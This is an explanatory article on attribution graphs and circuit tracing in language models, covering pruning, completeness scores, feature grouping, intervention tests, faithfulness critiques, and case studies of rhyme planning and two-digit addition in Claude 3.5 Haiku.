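The influences add up to 2.32. Features f2 and f1 together make up 57% of this, and the token brings the share to 84%. If we keep nodes until their combined share passes 80%, we keep these three and remove the error node.

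With the error node gone, f2 gets all its input from f1, and the output gets 0.78 from f2 and 0.22 from f1. The edge from the token to f1 now scores 1, the edges from f1 to f2 and from f2 to the output score 0.78 each, and the direct edge from f1 to the output scores 0.22. The first three make up 92% of the total score, so a 98% threshold keeps all four edges. A 90% threshold would remove the direct edge.

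On real prompts, the default thresholds typically keep 1 in 10 nodes and 1 in 500 edges, though these fractions vary with prompt length. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) applied the same thresholds to a 14-turn conversation with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, using features that described whole turns instead of single tokens. Pruning kept about 1,300 of the 7,239 nodes (about 1 in 6) and about 110,000 of the 10.4 million edges (about 1 in 95).

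Ameisen and colleagues chose their thresholds by hand to keep the important paths while making the graphs small enough to read. They call these thresholds arbitrary.

Step 1 also discards the sign of each edge by taking absolute values, so a feature that suppresses the output counts as much as one that promotes it. Suppose a feature receives +5 from one source and −4 from another. Its preactivation is 1, but the algorithm records shares of 56% and 44%. High influence therefore means that a node is involved in producing the output, and a researcher has to check the signed edges to see whether the node promotes or suppresses it.

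### Completeness and replacement scores

Part of the influence in every graph comes from error nodes, and two scores measure how much. Every path to the output starts at either a prompt token or an error node. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens through features alone. In the example, the token has an influence of 0.62 and the error node 0.38, so the replacement score is 0.62.

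The completeness score looks at one step at a time. Der and colleagues define it as the fraction of each node's input edges that come from features or tokens and not from errors, weighted by that node's influence on the output. In the example, this fraction is 1 for f1, 0.6 for f2 and 0.9 for the output. The weights are 0.62 for f1, 0.70 for f2 and 1 for the output, since the pruning code sets the weight of an output node to its probability and this graph has only one. The score is then

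(0.62 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.9) / (0.62 + 0.70 + 1) = 1.94 / 2.32 ≈ 0.84

The completeness score includes partial explanations, so the 0.6 of the second feature's input that comes from f1 counts toward it. The replacement score counts only paths that reach a token.

The average path length links the two scores. The replacement score is 1 − 0.38, and the completeness score is 1 − 0.38/2.32, where 2.32 is the average number of edges from the token or error where a path starts to the output. For a given replacement score, a graph with longer paths therefore has a higher completeness score.

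This helps make sense of the scores that Ameisen and colleagues published for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which 18L completes with "telephone". Both replacement models had 10 million features.

| Replacement model | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| PLTs | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two graphs have almost the same completeness, but 61% of the influence can be traced back to the prompt in the CLT graph and only 37% in the PLT graph. If both scores are calculated as above, the average path has about 2 edges in the CLT graph and 2.9 in the PLT graph. A similar share of the input at each step comes from errors in both graphs, but the PLT paths have more steps, so more of their total influence traces back to errors instead of the prompt.

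Ameisen and colleagues also averaged the scores over a set of pretraining texts. Switching from PLTs to a CLT improved them most, and adding features gave large but diminishing gains. The CLT's advantage doesn't necessarily mean that its graphs are more faithful to the model, because a CLT that skips real intermediate steps also has shorter paths, which raise its replacement score.

Neither score measures whether the features are interpretable, so a graph made entirely of unintelligible features would score 1 on both if the reconstruction were perfect. Scores may not be comparable between prompts of very different lengths. Der and colleagues found that both scores rose as conversations went from two turns to six, but did not settle on a cause. Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to compare versions of the method and to find prompts on which it does badly, rather than as targets to optimise.

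### How much to prune

The same scores show what pruning costs, if the removed nodes count as errors. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which 18L completes with "SG":

| Share of node influence kept | Completeness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.8 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 27 |

Lowering the pruning threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes but reduces completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. The default is already in the range where further pruning sharply reduces completeness. It leaves 55 nodes for this prompt, few enough to inspect one by one, but other pruned graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

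A pruned graph can also look more complete than it is. In the worked example, the algorithm removed the error node, leaving an unbroken path from the token to the output. The replacement score is still 0.62 because the error's contribution remains unexplained. The diagram alone does not show this, so it needs to be read together with the scores.

### From raw graph to labelled diagram: the "DAG" prompt

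Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the whole procedure on an invented acronym. They gave 18L the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". Since the organisation doesn't exist, the model can't have memorised its acronym. The tokenizer marks capitals with a separate "Caps Lock" token, so the model's output is the single token "dag", which is the graph's output node.

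The prompt has about eight tokens. At 18L's average of 88 active features per token, this would give around 700 feature nodes, plus the error nodes. The program computes the edges into each feature and into "dag", then prunes the graph. The procedure is automatic up to this point, so anyone with the same model, CLT and thresholds would get the same graph.

The researchers then open the pruned graph in an interactive viewer. Clicking on a node shows which nodes contribute most to it, which nodes it contributes to most, the texts on which its feature is most active, and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. They work backwards from "dag" along the strongest edges and label each feature.

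The easiest features to label are the early ones that respond to a word such as "Digital" and the late ones that promote a particular continuation. The researchers give the late ones labels such as "say DAG" or "say D_", where the underscore stands for any letter. To label the more abstract features in the middle layers, they consider the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote and their connections in the graph. They sometimes started from labels written by a language model but generally found human labels more reliable. They report finding a lot of structure even with imperfect labels.

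Next, the researchers group features into supernodes. Three features are active on "Digital" in this prompt, and each responds to the word in different cases and contexts. These differences don't matter for the acronym, which only requires that the word start with D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers merge them into one supernode. The "say D_" supernode contains six features, and the "say _A" supernode contains only one.

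The finished diagram has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". The features for each word promote features for saying its first letter in the right place. For example, "Analytics" promotes "say _A", which feeds into "say DA_" and then "say DAG", in layer 13 and later. The "Digital" path also feeds into "say DA_". Each group also has a direct edge to the output, which represents influence that travels through attention heads without passing through another feature. Two more groups, which the researchers label as being in an acronym and being at an N at the start of one, also promote "dag". They are consistent with the task, since the model has to continue an acronym and the prompt already supplies the N.

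"National" has almost no influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects the attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed.

### Which steps rest on judgement

Once the researchers have chosen the groups, a formula gives the edges between them. For a source group S and a target group T, the weight is an average over the features t in T:

edge from S to T = Σ_t f(t) × (share of t's input that comes from S) / Σ_t f(t)

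Here f(t) is the share of t's input that comes from outside T. Suppose T has two features. The first gets all its input from outside T, half of it from S. The second gets 0.8 of its input from the first and 0.2 from outside T, including 0.1 from S. The edge from S to T then has weight (1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 1.2 ≈ 0.43, while a plain average would give 0.30. The second feature has less effect on the result because most of its input comes from within T.

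Ameisen and colleagues group features by hand. Depending on the prompt, they group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges. They generally want the features in a group to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. They tried clustering features automatically by their decoder vectors or their connections, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Hanna and colleagues describe both labelling and grouping as highly manual.

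Some of these groupings are loose. The "Michael Jordan" group that includes the "synergy" feature also contains features for other celebrities. The researchers accept such features if they share the aspect that matters for the prompt.

The researchers choose that aspect to suit the claim they want to make about the mechanism, so the grouping already depends partly on the explanation it is supposed to support. The risk is small with "Digital", because the three features clearly respond to the same word. It is greater for abstract features in the middle layers, where a different researcher might group the features differently and reach a different explanation. Ameisen and colleagues don't score how coherent their groups are, but they publish the interactive graphs so that readers can judge whether the groupings are sensible.

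The last choice is what to leave out of the published diagram. Ameisen and colleagues don't measure how much of the output the remaining parts explain, but the website Neuronpedia does. Its versions of the completeness and replacement scores count only features that someone has placed in a group, according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), which tries to automate the labelling and grouping. A replacement score of 0.6 on Neuronpedia means that 60% of the influence from the prompt to the output flows through the grouped features. In Ameisen and colleagues' version of the score, that 60% can flow through any feature in the graph.

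## How do the researchers check that a graph describes the real model?

The local replacement model gives the same answer as the original model because the procedure adds back every error. A graph drawn from it can still be wrong about how the original model reached that answer. Lindsey and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it in Haiku itself. In these experiments, called interventions, they suppress or strengthen a group of features, let the model continue, and check whether other features and the answer change as they should if the graph is right.

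### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

In the graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the "Dallas" features promote the "Texas" features. The "capital" features promote a group labelled "say a capital", which pushes the model towards naming some capital. "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "say Austin", which raises the logit for "Austin". The graph also has a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses "Texas".

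If Haiku works this way, suppressing the "Dallas" group of features should weaken the "Texas" and "say Austin" groups but not "say a capital", because the prompt still asks for a capital. Lindsey and colleagues found this pattern. When they suppressed "capital" instead, "say a capital" and "say Austin" weakened while "Texas" stayed largely unchanged. Haiku's answers also changed sensibly. With "Dallas" suppressed, it named the capitals of other states, and with "say a capital" suppressed, it completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. The researchers had labelled and grouped the features before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results.

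Suppressing "Dallas" doesn't show which route the model took, however, since the two-step route and the shortcut both start there. A better test is to change the intermediate step, "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues traced a second prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is", and got a graph of the same shape, with "Oakland", "California" and "say Sacramento" in the corresponding places. They then suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features from the Oakland prompt, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

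The prompt still contained "Dallas", so a model that relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin should have kept answering "Austin". The swap is good evidence that Haiku can take whichever state is represented at this stage and produce its capital, and that the shortcut isn't strong enough to prevent this. It doesn't measure how much each route contributed to the unaltered answer, so we still depend on the graph for that.

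Lindsey and colleagues also swapped in features for places that aren't US states. This changed the answer too, but they sometimes had to inject the features more strongly. They suggest that such features fit less naturally into a computation that the prompt has set up for a state.

A graph can also imply that two groups don't affect each other, which is worth testing because a strong intervention might disturb everything. The research model 18L completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at a probability of 65%. In its graph, one path starts at "sport" and promotes sports in general, while another starts at "Michael Jordan" and promotes basketball. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed each starting group in turn. Each time, the logit for "basketball" changed a lot and the other group changed much less, as expected of parallel paths.

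### Switching off a feature that writes to many layers

A researcher switches off a feature in a per-layer transcoder by subtracting its contribution from the output of one MLP layer. A CLT feature contributes to many layers, and subtracting at each of them while the model runs can remove the same thing twice. Suppose a feature contributes to layers 2 and 3. Layer 3 may produce its part of the contribution only because of what layer 2 adds to the residual stream. If so, subtracting the contribution at layer 2 also eliminates the one at layer 3, and subtracting again at layer 3 removes too much. Ameisen and colleagues warn that this double counting could become quite large over many layers.

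The researchers use constrained patching to avoid subtracting a feature's effect twice. They pick a range of layers, take the MLP outputs recorded on the unaltered prompt, and calculate what those outputs would be with the feature changed. They hold the MLPs in the range to these values, so none of them can react to the change, and let the original model run normally from the end of the range. They also keep the attention patterns from the unaltered prompt, so the experiments, like the graphs, leave out any effect a feature has on where the model attends.

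The two-layer toy case from the earlier sections shows what this method can test. Feature A has an activation of 2 and writes to both layers. It also supplies half the input to feature C, which promotes "Austin". The table compares ways of switching A off.

| Intervention | MLP output at layer 2 | Logits for "Austin" and "Houston" |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 1) | 7 and 5 |
| Constrained patching at layers 1 and 2 | (5, 0) | 7 and 2 |
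| Constrained patching at layer 1 only | whatever the original MLP computes | 3 and 2 if the graph is right |
| Iterative patching at layers 1 and 2 | (1, 0) | 3 and 2 |

Every version begins by subtracting A's contribution of (0, 2) from the first MLP output, (0, 3), so the stream entering layer 2 is (2, 2) instead of (2, 4).

If the patch covers both layers, we also subtract A's contribution of (0, 1) from the second MLP output. The logit for "Houston" falls by 3, which is the weight of the edge from A to "Houston" in the graph. This match is no evidence that the graph describes the original model, because the CLT's decoder vectors determine both the edge and the patch, so the two would match whatever the original model computes. A also feeds C, which feeds "Austin", but the logit for "Austin" doesn't change because the patch holds the rest of the second MLP's output fixed, including C's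 contribution.

If the patch covers only layer 1, the original MLP at layer 2 receives (2, 2) and computes its own output. C's preactivation falls from 4 to 2, again automatically, because it is the dot product of C's encoder vector with the altered stream. This is below C's threshold of 3.5, so according to the graph C switches off and the logit for "Austin" drops from 7 to 3. The logit in the original model can differ from this prediction. If the second MLP still produces (5, 1), the logit stays at 7 and the graph was wrong about C's role.

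Ameisen and colleagues make the same point about longer chains. Suppose a graph shows A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a token. If a researcher suppresses A, B is nearly guaranteed to fall, and it is certain to fall if the patch ends at the layer where B reads the residual stream. The experiment tests whether C also falls and the token becomes less likely. Lindsey and colleagues note that this may not happen, because the indirect effect may not exist in the original model. Even a direct effect can fail to appear beyond the patched layers if mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm it.

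So for the Dallas prompt, some of the fall in "Texas" after suppressing "Dallas" may have been automatic, depending on the layers involved. A new answer such as "Sacramento" is better evidence because it depends on everything the original model does after the patch. Lindsey and colleagues consider effects on the model's outputs the most important validation.

Unlike constrained patching, iterative patching lets the features inside the range react. The CLT recomputes its features from the altered stream at each layer, so in the toy case C switches off and its contribution disappears too. But the CLT, not the original model, computes these knock-on effects, so the last row of the table agrees with the graph regardless of what the original model would have done. Repeated encoding and decoding can also make errors cascade. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for testing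 the connections in a graph.

### How well do the graphs predict interventions in general?

The case studies concern prompts on which the researchers had found something interesting, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran interventions in bulk. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. A feature's influence on the output, summed over all paths in the graph, predicted this effect better than its direct edge to the output, which predicted it better than the strength of the feature's activation. This supports using influence to decide which nodes to keep when pruning the graph.

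They then tested pairs of features by patching each feature from its own layer through two layers later and recording the relative change in the features downstream. Averaged over 20 prompts, the Spearman correlation between influence in the graph and measured change was 0.72. A Spearman correlation compares rankings, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for no relation. In the plotted examples, few pairs had a large influence but no change, or a large change but little influence.

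A correlation of 0.72 makes the graph a useful guide to which connections matter, but a ranking can be right even if the predicted sizes are wrong. Influence also has no sign, so the researchers used the absolute size of each change. A connection would therefore still count as a success if one feature promoted another in the graph but suppressed it in the model. Some of the agreement may also be automatic for features that read the stream inside the patched layers.

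In a broader test of the whole local replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to it and to the original model at a single token position, then compared how the activations in later layers shifted. One layer after the change, the shifts in the two models had, on average, a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of at least 0.36, whatever their lengths. If these averages are typical, the replacement model gets the size of the shift about right one layer on, and most of the error is in the shift's direction.

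The agreement depends somewhat on what the researchers changed. They tried altering an earlier feature, adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, and adding a random direction. Across these changes and different starting layers, the similarity one layer later was roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for 18L's 10-million-feature CLT. They consider changes to earlier features the most realistic, because random directions may have little effect on the model and the replacement model is most sensitive to encoder vectors.

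The discrepancies compound over further layers. The direction of the shift drifts gradually, but its size can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators cause the error in size. In the original model, a change that enlarges the residual stream also enlarges the denominator, which dampens the change. The local replacement model keeps the old denominator, so it lacks this dampening.

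Larger CLTs reconstruct the MLP outputs better, but they did slightly worse on direction and considerably worse on size. Better reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee a more faithful mechanism. The CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen improved the completeness and replacement scores as well as the reconstruction, but this doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, because a CLT that skips steps can also score well.

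Per-layer transcoders don't solve the problem either. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, they matched the direction of the shifts about as well as CLTs did. Their error was lower than that of CLTs one layer after the change, but in the largest per-layer transcoders it grew slightly faster over several layers, perhaps because the paths through them are longer.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these results seem at odds with the successful interventions in the case studies. But those interventions are an easier test, since they mostly check whether a group of features goes up or down, not by how much. The researchers conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate "at a very coarse level" and that there is substantial room to make them more faithful.

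### Strong pushes, chosen layers and whole groups

The interventions often work only if the researchers push feature activations below zero. To suppress a group of features on the acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied its activations by −1. For "say _A", a group with a single feature, this had only a minor effect on the answer "DAG", and they had to multiply by −5 to get a clear effect. When they add features that were inactive on a prompt, they often use activations well above those features' normal range. They call their choice of strengths somewhat ad hoc.

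The researchers suspect they have to overcompensate because each intervention captures only part of a mechanism. A single feature is often one of many with a similar role, and the others stay active when it is suppressed. A constrained patch also ends at some layer, which leaves the feature's contributions to later layers in place. The intervention leaves the CLT's errors unchanged too, so information about Texas that the CLT failed to capture can still reach the later layers. Other parts of the model may also become active and correct for the change.

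This is plausible, but strong pushes also put the model in states it may never reach on ordinary text, where features could have effects they don't normally have. Disrupting an answer this way is much easier than producing a particular different one, so getting "Sacramento" is stronger evidence for the graph than losing "Austin".

The choice of layers raises a similar concern. Ameisen and colleagues typically try many end points for the patch and use the one with the largest effect, which makes a connection look stronger than it would at a layer chosen beforehand. But an end point fixed in advance could hide an effect. For example, the "Analytics" features in the acronym graph work mainly through groups in layers 13 and later. A patch that ends before layer 13 lets these groups respond, while one that covers their layers holds their contributions fixed and hides the effect.

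The researchers also tend to change whole groups of features at once and check only the direction of the effects. A graph implies much more, including the size of each feature's effect on each later one. They write that ideally they could predict what happens to any feature when they perturb any other at any layer.

An intervention can also seem to confirm a route that Haiku doesn't use, and stronger or finer interventions wouldn't fix this. If the CLT had skipped the Texas step and connected "Dallas" directly to "Austin", suppressing "Dallas" in Haiku would still make "Austin" less likely, because it would remove Texas from the real computation. The researchers tested the Texas step in the actual graph more rigorously, by swapping it for another state. They have no comparable test for a direct connection like this one.

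### The same output from a different mechanism

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses the Texas and Austin graph to make a more general objection. It argues that researchers consider a CLT faithful if its outputs match the original model's, but that matching outputs can't distinguish between two mechanisms that always produce the same output. Anthropic's standard is slightly different, because Ameisen and colleagues define mechanistic faithfulness by how the two models respond to perturbations. But part of the objection still applies, because responses to perturbations are also behaviour, and two mechanisms that respond alike to every perturbation anyone has tried may still differ.

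A small perturbation can often distinguish the original layer's mechanism from the transcoder's. In Olah's absolute-value example, the transcoder learned an extra feature for an input whose first three entries are 1, which makes the first three outputs (1, 1, 1). A single feature could produce these outputs by adding the three entries, subtracting 2 and writing the result to all three positions. If we lower the first entry to 0.5, the original layer gives (0.5, 1, 1), but the feature alone gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), because the sum has dropped from 3 to 2.5.

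The Jacobian of a layer records this kind of difference. It is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the three entries here, the original layer's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, since each output depends only on its own input. The extra feature's Jacobian is all ones. Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two tables to the training loss:

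‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

Here J_MLP is the Jacobian of the original layer and J_TC is that of the transcoder. Computing both Jacobians in full would take an enormous amount of computation for a real model. Olah instead draws a random vector v and compares J_MLP·v with J_TC·v, which takes little computation and gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant. The penalty removed the extra feature but also left some of the others slightly rotated. A transcoder might also satisfy the Jacobian penalty in an unintended way, by learning features with large weights and very negative offsets. Such features would be only weakly active, so they would add little to a sparsity penalty based on activation strength, but their large weights would still change the Jacobian.

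Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the agreement between Jacobians in a real model, Gemma 3 4B, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two tables are proportional. For per-layer transcoders, it was about 0.3. They separated out what they call neuron features, whose encoder and decoder vectors closely match those of a single MLP neuron. The similarity was also about 0.3 with the neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 with all the other features together.

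The 0.3 isn't directly comparable to Ameisen and colleagues' 0.8. It covers one MLP's response to changes in every direction, while the 0.8 comes from a different model and covers changes along features the CLT has learned. It also isn't clear what a good score would be, since Olah expects superposition to blur the original layer's Jacobian. But the blurring doesn't obviously explain why the neuron features do so much better than the rest.

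Features that reflect something in the model should also reappear when a researcher retrains the transcoder from a different random start. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this at one layer of Gemma 3 4B. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the second run, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 had a match, or about 2%. Two researchers who trained wide transcoders on the same layer could therefore draw graphs with largely different features. However, the features that recur are active more often than most.

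In a case study of addition in Llama-3.1-8B, interventions on the neuron features also had a larger effect. Other researchers had already traced this skill to 28 neurons in one layer. When Shabalin and Piotrowski suppressed the contributions of the transcoder features that match these neurons, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. Less closely matched features wrote to the same part of the residual stream but had no strong effect.

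Their evidence on CLTs is preliminary. In two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, features that used their cross-layer decoders more resembled their nearest neuron less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They take this to suggest that the cross-layer connections aren't faithful to the original model. But a feature that correctly combines work spread over several layers wouldn't resemble any single neuron either, so the correlation isn't conclusive evidence that the connections are unfaithful.

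Researchers can check a transcoder directly in a model whose true features are known, such as the testbed in *Sparse Transformer* (2026). The transcoders' output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for the decoder vectors of SAEs. Transcoders scored higher than SAEs across several training methods, with three random seeds for each. But 0.709 still corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, even though the transcoders' reconstruction error was only 1%. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies a similar idea to a mechanism that researchers had already worked out in an ordinary language model.

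Interventions remain the main test for models whose mechanisms nobody knows, and researchers can make them more systematic. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts circuit tracing to FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images. For each of 86 graphs, the researchers switch off the 30 most influential features one at a time in the unmodified model and compare the effect on each of the other 29 with the influence shown in the graph. They test all pairs of these features rather than picking some by hand, so the test includes connections that no one had thought to investigate. However, the 86 graphs come from the paper's case studies, so they aren't an independent sample of what the model does.

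## What did the graphs show about rhyming, addition and concepts shared across languages?

According to Anthropic's own summary of the two papers, the attribution graph of a short poem convinced the researchers that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes, though they had set out to show that it doesn't.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The researchers prompted Haiku for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". When they took the most likely token at every step, Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The last word has to rhyme with "grab it" and also fit a line about wanting a carrot. A model that writes one word at a time could improvise, writing most of the line without regard to the rhyme and then picking a last word that meets both requirements. The researchers expected a graph with one path for the rhyme and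 one for the meaning, meeting at the end of the line.

Tracing back from "rabbit", Lindsey and colleagues instead found an important group of features at the newline token between the two lines. Features active on "it" activate features for the rhyming sound, labelled "eet/it/et". These activate features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", when Haiku still has six words to write before the rhyme. The candidate features have positive edges to "say rabbit" features at the last position, which raise the logit for "rabbit". Other features in the full graph promote parts of possible endings, such as the "ab" sound in "grab".

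The graph therefore suggests that Haiku plans, in the sense that it represents a possible last word before starting the line and later uses that representation. To test this, the researchers suppressed the planned words and the rhyming sound at the newline, or injected different ones. This strongly changed the probabilities for the last word, as it should if the graph is right.

The researchers then repeated an intervention at each token separately. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features, added a "green" feature found in another poem, and measured the probability of a different last word. Only the intervention at the newline had any effect. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at the newline, so there was little to suppress elsewhere, but "green" could be added at any token and still made no difference outside the newline. Later positions apparently retrieve the planned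 word from the newline, though the graph can't show why attention heads attend to it.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out that an effect at a single position isn't enough to establish planning. If that position is right before the rhyme, the intervention could simply be pushing the next word, which is compatible with improvisation. Jacopin found this pattern in small open models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes positions where a researcher can decode the coming rhyme from positions where changing the model's internal state changes the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues have evidence that, for this couplet, the line break in Haiku is both kinds of position.

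The planned word also affects the words that lead up to it. The researchers computed a second graph for the word "like", three words before the rhyme. In it, the same "rabbit" features promote features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". Without a comparison, a rabbit has no obvious place in a sentence about a man's hunger. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku chose different wording that suited "habit". They describe this as working backwards from a goal. This may not be true of every model that plans, since *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that larger Qwen-3 models planned their rhymes forward but not backward.

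Lindsey and colleagues also had Haiku regenerate the whole second line after each intervention, with 500 samples per experiment. Haiku restructured the line to reach an ending that matched the intervention.

The researchers also tested injecting the "rabbit" and "green" features on a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Since 70% of 25 isn't a whole number, the figure probably counts the two injections separately, as 35 out of 50. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light". Without an injection, Haiku's next line ended in "night". With "rabbit" injected, the line became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". The injected endings don't rhyme, and some barely make sense, such as "who tried to be helpful and green" in a poem about a bot named Claude.

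In one published example, the line with "rabbit" injected ends in "a timid hare". Perhaps only the "green" version of that poem counted as a success. The example still suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word, so the plan may be partly about meaning.

The 70% figure measures how often Haiku follows a plan that the researchers placed at the line break, not how often it plans by itself. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated. Their CLT may have no features for the planned words in the other half, or Haiku may not always plan, and the graphs can't distinguish between the two. Jacopin adds that the paper doesn't document how strongly the researchers pushed the features, which makes the experiment harder to repeat.

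It is also unclear how Haiku would represent a more complicated plan. In the couplet, it appears to represent two alternatives with the features for both words active at once. This would not work for a plan with no existing feature, and Lindsey and colleagues presume that features combine in some way to represent such a plan. They are also unsure about a late feature that lowers the logit for "rabbit" just when that word is likely, while raising the logits for the fragments "ra" and "bit". They suspect that such features regulate how confident the model's predictions are.

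### Adding 36 and 59

With poems, researchers have to infer what a feature represents from a sample of texts, but with addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check features on every possible input. They gave Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activity at the "=" sign on a grid, with one number along each axis. A feature that depends on the sum appears as a diagonal line or band. One that depends on the last digits of the two numbers appears as a regular pattern of dots. The prompts start with "calc:" because the research model 18L does much better with it. On these prompts, 18L's most likely answer is right 98.6% of the time and Haiku's is always right.

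The graph for "calc: 36+59=" contains several paths that run in parallel:

- The last-digit path starts from features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. They feed a feature that is active when the model has to add two such numbers, and this promotes features for a sum ending in 5.
- The rough path starts from features for the approximate size of each number. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and this feeds one for a sum near 92.
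- A third path, of moderate precision, also estimates the size of the sum.

Together they promote features for a sum ending in 95, and then the answer "95". The rough estimate of 92 is 3 too low, but 95 is still the nearest number ending in 5, since 85 is 7 away. The last digit is enough to determine the sum as long as the estimate is within 4 of it.

Ameisen and colleagues call the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 a lookup-table feature, because it works like one entry in a memorised table of single-digit sums. They also show why some such step is necessary. A feature computes its preactivation by adding a contribution from the first number to a contribution from the second. Suppose we want a single feature that detects a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers. It has to be active for 1+4 and for 2+3. But

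preactivation(1+4) + preactivation(2+3) = preactivation(1+3) + preactivation(2+4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If both terms on the left are above the feature's threshold, at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then also be active for a sum of 4 or a sum of 6. The model can avoid this by first detecting particular pairs, such as 1 and 4, and then letting all the pairs that add up to 5 activate the same sum feature. The argument applies to the model's own neurons as well as to CLT features, so the lookup step is probably more than a peculiarity of the CLT.

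The researchers tested the graph by multiplying the activations of one group of features at a time by −1 and checking Haiku's output. The table gives the results for the last-digit path and the combined sum.

| Features suppressed | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | 98 |
| Second number ends in 9 | 91 |
| Lookup feature for 6 and 9 | spread over a range of about 5 |
| Sum ends in 95 | spread over a wider range |

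Suppressing the last digit of either number weakened the whole last-digit path but left the rough path, including the features for a sum near 92, mostly intact. Suppressing the numbers' approximate sizes did the reverse. These results are good evidence that Haiku computes the sum's size and last digit largely separately.

The individual answers are harder to explain. Doubling the remaining digit accounts for only one of them. Without the 6, Haiku answered 98, which fits 9 + 9 = 18, but it answered 91 without the 9, where 6 + 6 = 12 would give 92. Ameisen and colleagues advise readers to take "such numerology" with a grain of salt. Multiplying by −1 also pushes the features below zero, so there is little reason to expect the model to behave as if it had been given a different digit. Both answers stay in the nineties, as expected from the graph if the rough path survives.

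The same structure extends beyond 36 and 59. The researchers looked at the fixed weights between all the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums, and most of the connections made sense given what the two features respond to. For example, features for saying a number ending in 5 receive input from the lookup features for 6+9 and 7+8. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers. This agrees with earlier findings that other language models solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many partial rules that each favour some answers. The graphs also show how those rules are connected.

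The evidence covers only short numbers, and a method that works for two digits may not work for more. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use* (2026) reports that training can improve how models represent numbers internally while their accuracy still collapses on sums with more digits. Lindsey and colleagues list how Haiku handles longer sums as an open question.

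### The same lookup feature in journals and star tables

Lindsey and colleagues found that many of the texts that activate the lookup feature for 6 and 9 contained no explicit arithmetic. One was a table of astronomical measurements. Earlier measurement periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the current one began at minute 6, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. Another was a table of business costs that rose by about $9,000 with each row. The previous row was $26,880, and the next number started with 35.

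Academic citations were a common case. A paper in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995. If a journal publishes one volume a year, a volume's year is its number plus the year before the journal began, which for *Polymer* is 1959. The model therefore has to add 36 and 1959, whose last digits are again 6 and 9. The graph contains five features that the researchers recognised from the simple sums, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and others for those founded in years ending in 0.

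The lookup feature also helped determine the answer. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9+9 ends in 8. This is clearer evidence than the suppression experiments on 36+59, because the swap should produce a specific new digit, and it did. Suppressing the lookup feature also changed the prediction, mostly through the sum and output features. Its direct effect on the answer was weak, so the intermediate steps in the graph seem to matter in Haiku too.

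The graphs don't show how the model recognises that a citation or a table calls for addition, or how it finds the numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues leave this for future work.

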